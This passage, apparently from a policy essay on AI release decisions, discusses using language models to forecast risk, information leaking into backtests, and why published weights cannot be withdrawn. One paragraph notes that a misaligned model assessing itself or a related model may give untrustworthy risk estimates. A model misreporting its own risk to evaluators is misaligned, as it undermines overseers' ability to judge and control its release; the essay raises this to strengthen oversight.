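AI systems already take part in this work. In Anthropic's August report, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the report's assessment of misalignment risk. A language model could also estimate a probability for every linked question at every gate, at little cost.

Testing those probabilities on past releases would be unreliable, because a model trained later may know what happened. Paleka and colleagues give several examples of later information leaking into such tests. When they searched for pages about Wuhan from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely discussed only after the pandemic began. A version of GPT-4o with a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a mid-November meeting between the US and Chinese presidents when a prompt told it that its cutoff was November. It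 may have guessed the date from earlier reports of a possible visit.

A forecaster tested on past questions can sometimes infer the answer from the question itself. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2025 who is tested on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If the forecaster knows that the question has already resolved, the answer must be No, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, an AI system asked to estimate the chance that a model released last year would cause human extinction can infer that it did not, because somebody is asking.

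AI estimates should therefore be recorded before each decision, alongside the developer's own, so that evaluators can compare the two on the same questions. But when a model assesses itself or a closely related model, its estimate is least trustworthy if it is misaligned, which is what the estimate is supposed to detect. Using models from other developers would reduce this conflict of interest, although models trained on similar data may miss the same risks.

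### Releases that can and can't be withdrawn

A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after publishing them. The same risk estimate can therefore justify releasing a model the first way but not publishing its weights.

In the earlier example, a developer put the risk at 3% overall, 9% if the safeguards failed and 1.5% if they held. Suppose that those risks are spread evenly over the first year, that the safeguard question resolves after three months, and that the developer withdraws the model if the answer is bad. A failure then exposes the public to only a quarter of the 9%, and the total risk is

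0.2 × 2.25% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 1.65%

With a threshold of 2%, the developer could offer the model on its own computers but shouldn't publish the weights, because the risk of publishing them is still 3%. The calculation assumes that withdrawing the model ends the danger. It wouldn't if someone had already stolen the weights or used the model to design a weapon.

Anthropic's report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, even for models that only its staff use, but grades catastrophic harm from each as "likely to be mitigated". The two should be scored differently. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the score should count only the estimate made at release, because the developer can't act on a later one. When the developer keeps control of the model, it decides each day whether to keep offering it, so a time-averaged score suits the estimates it makes after release.
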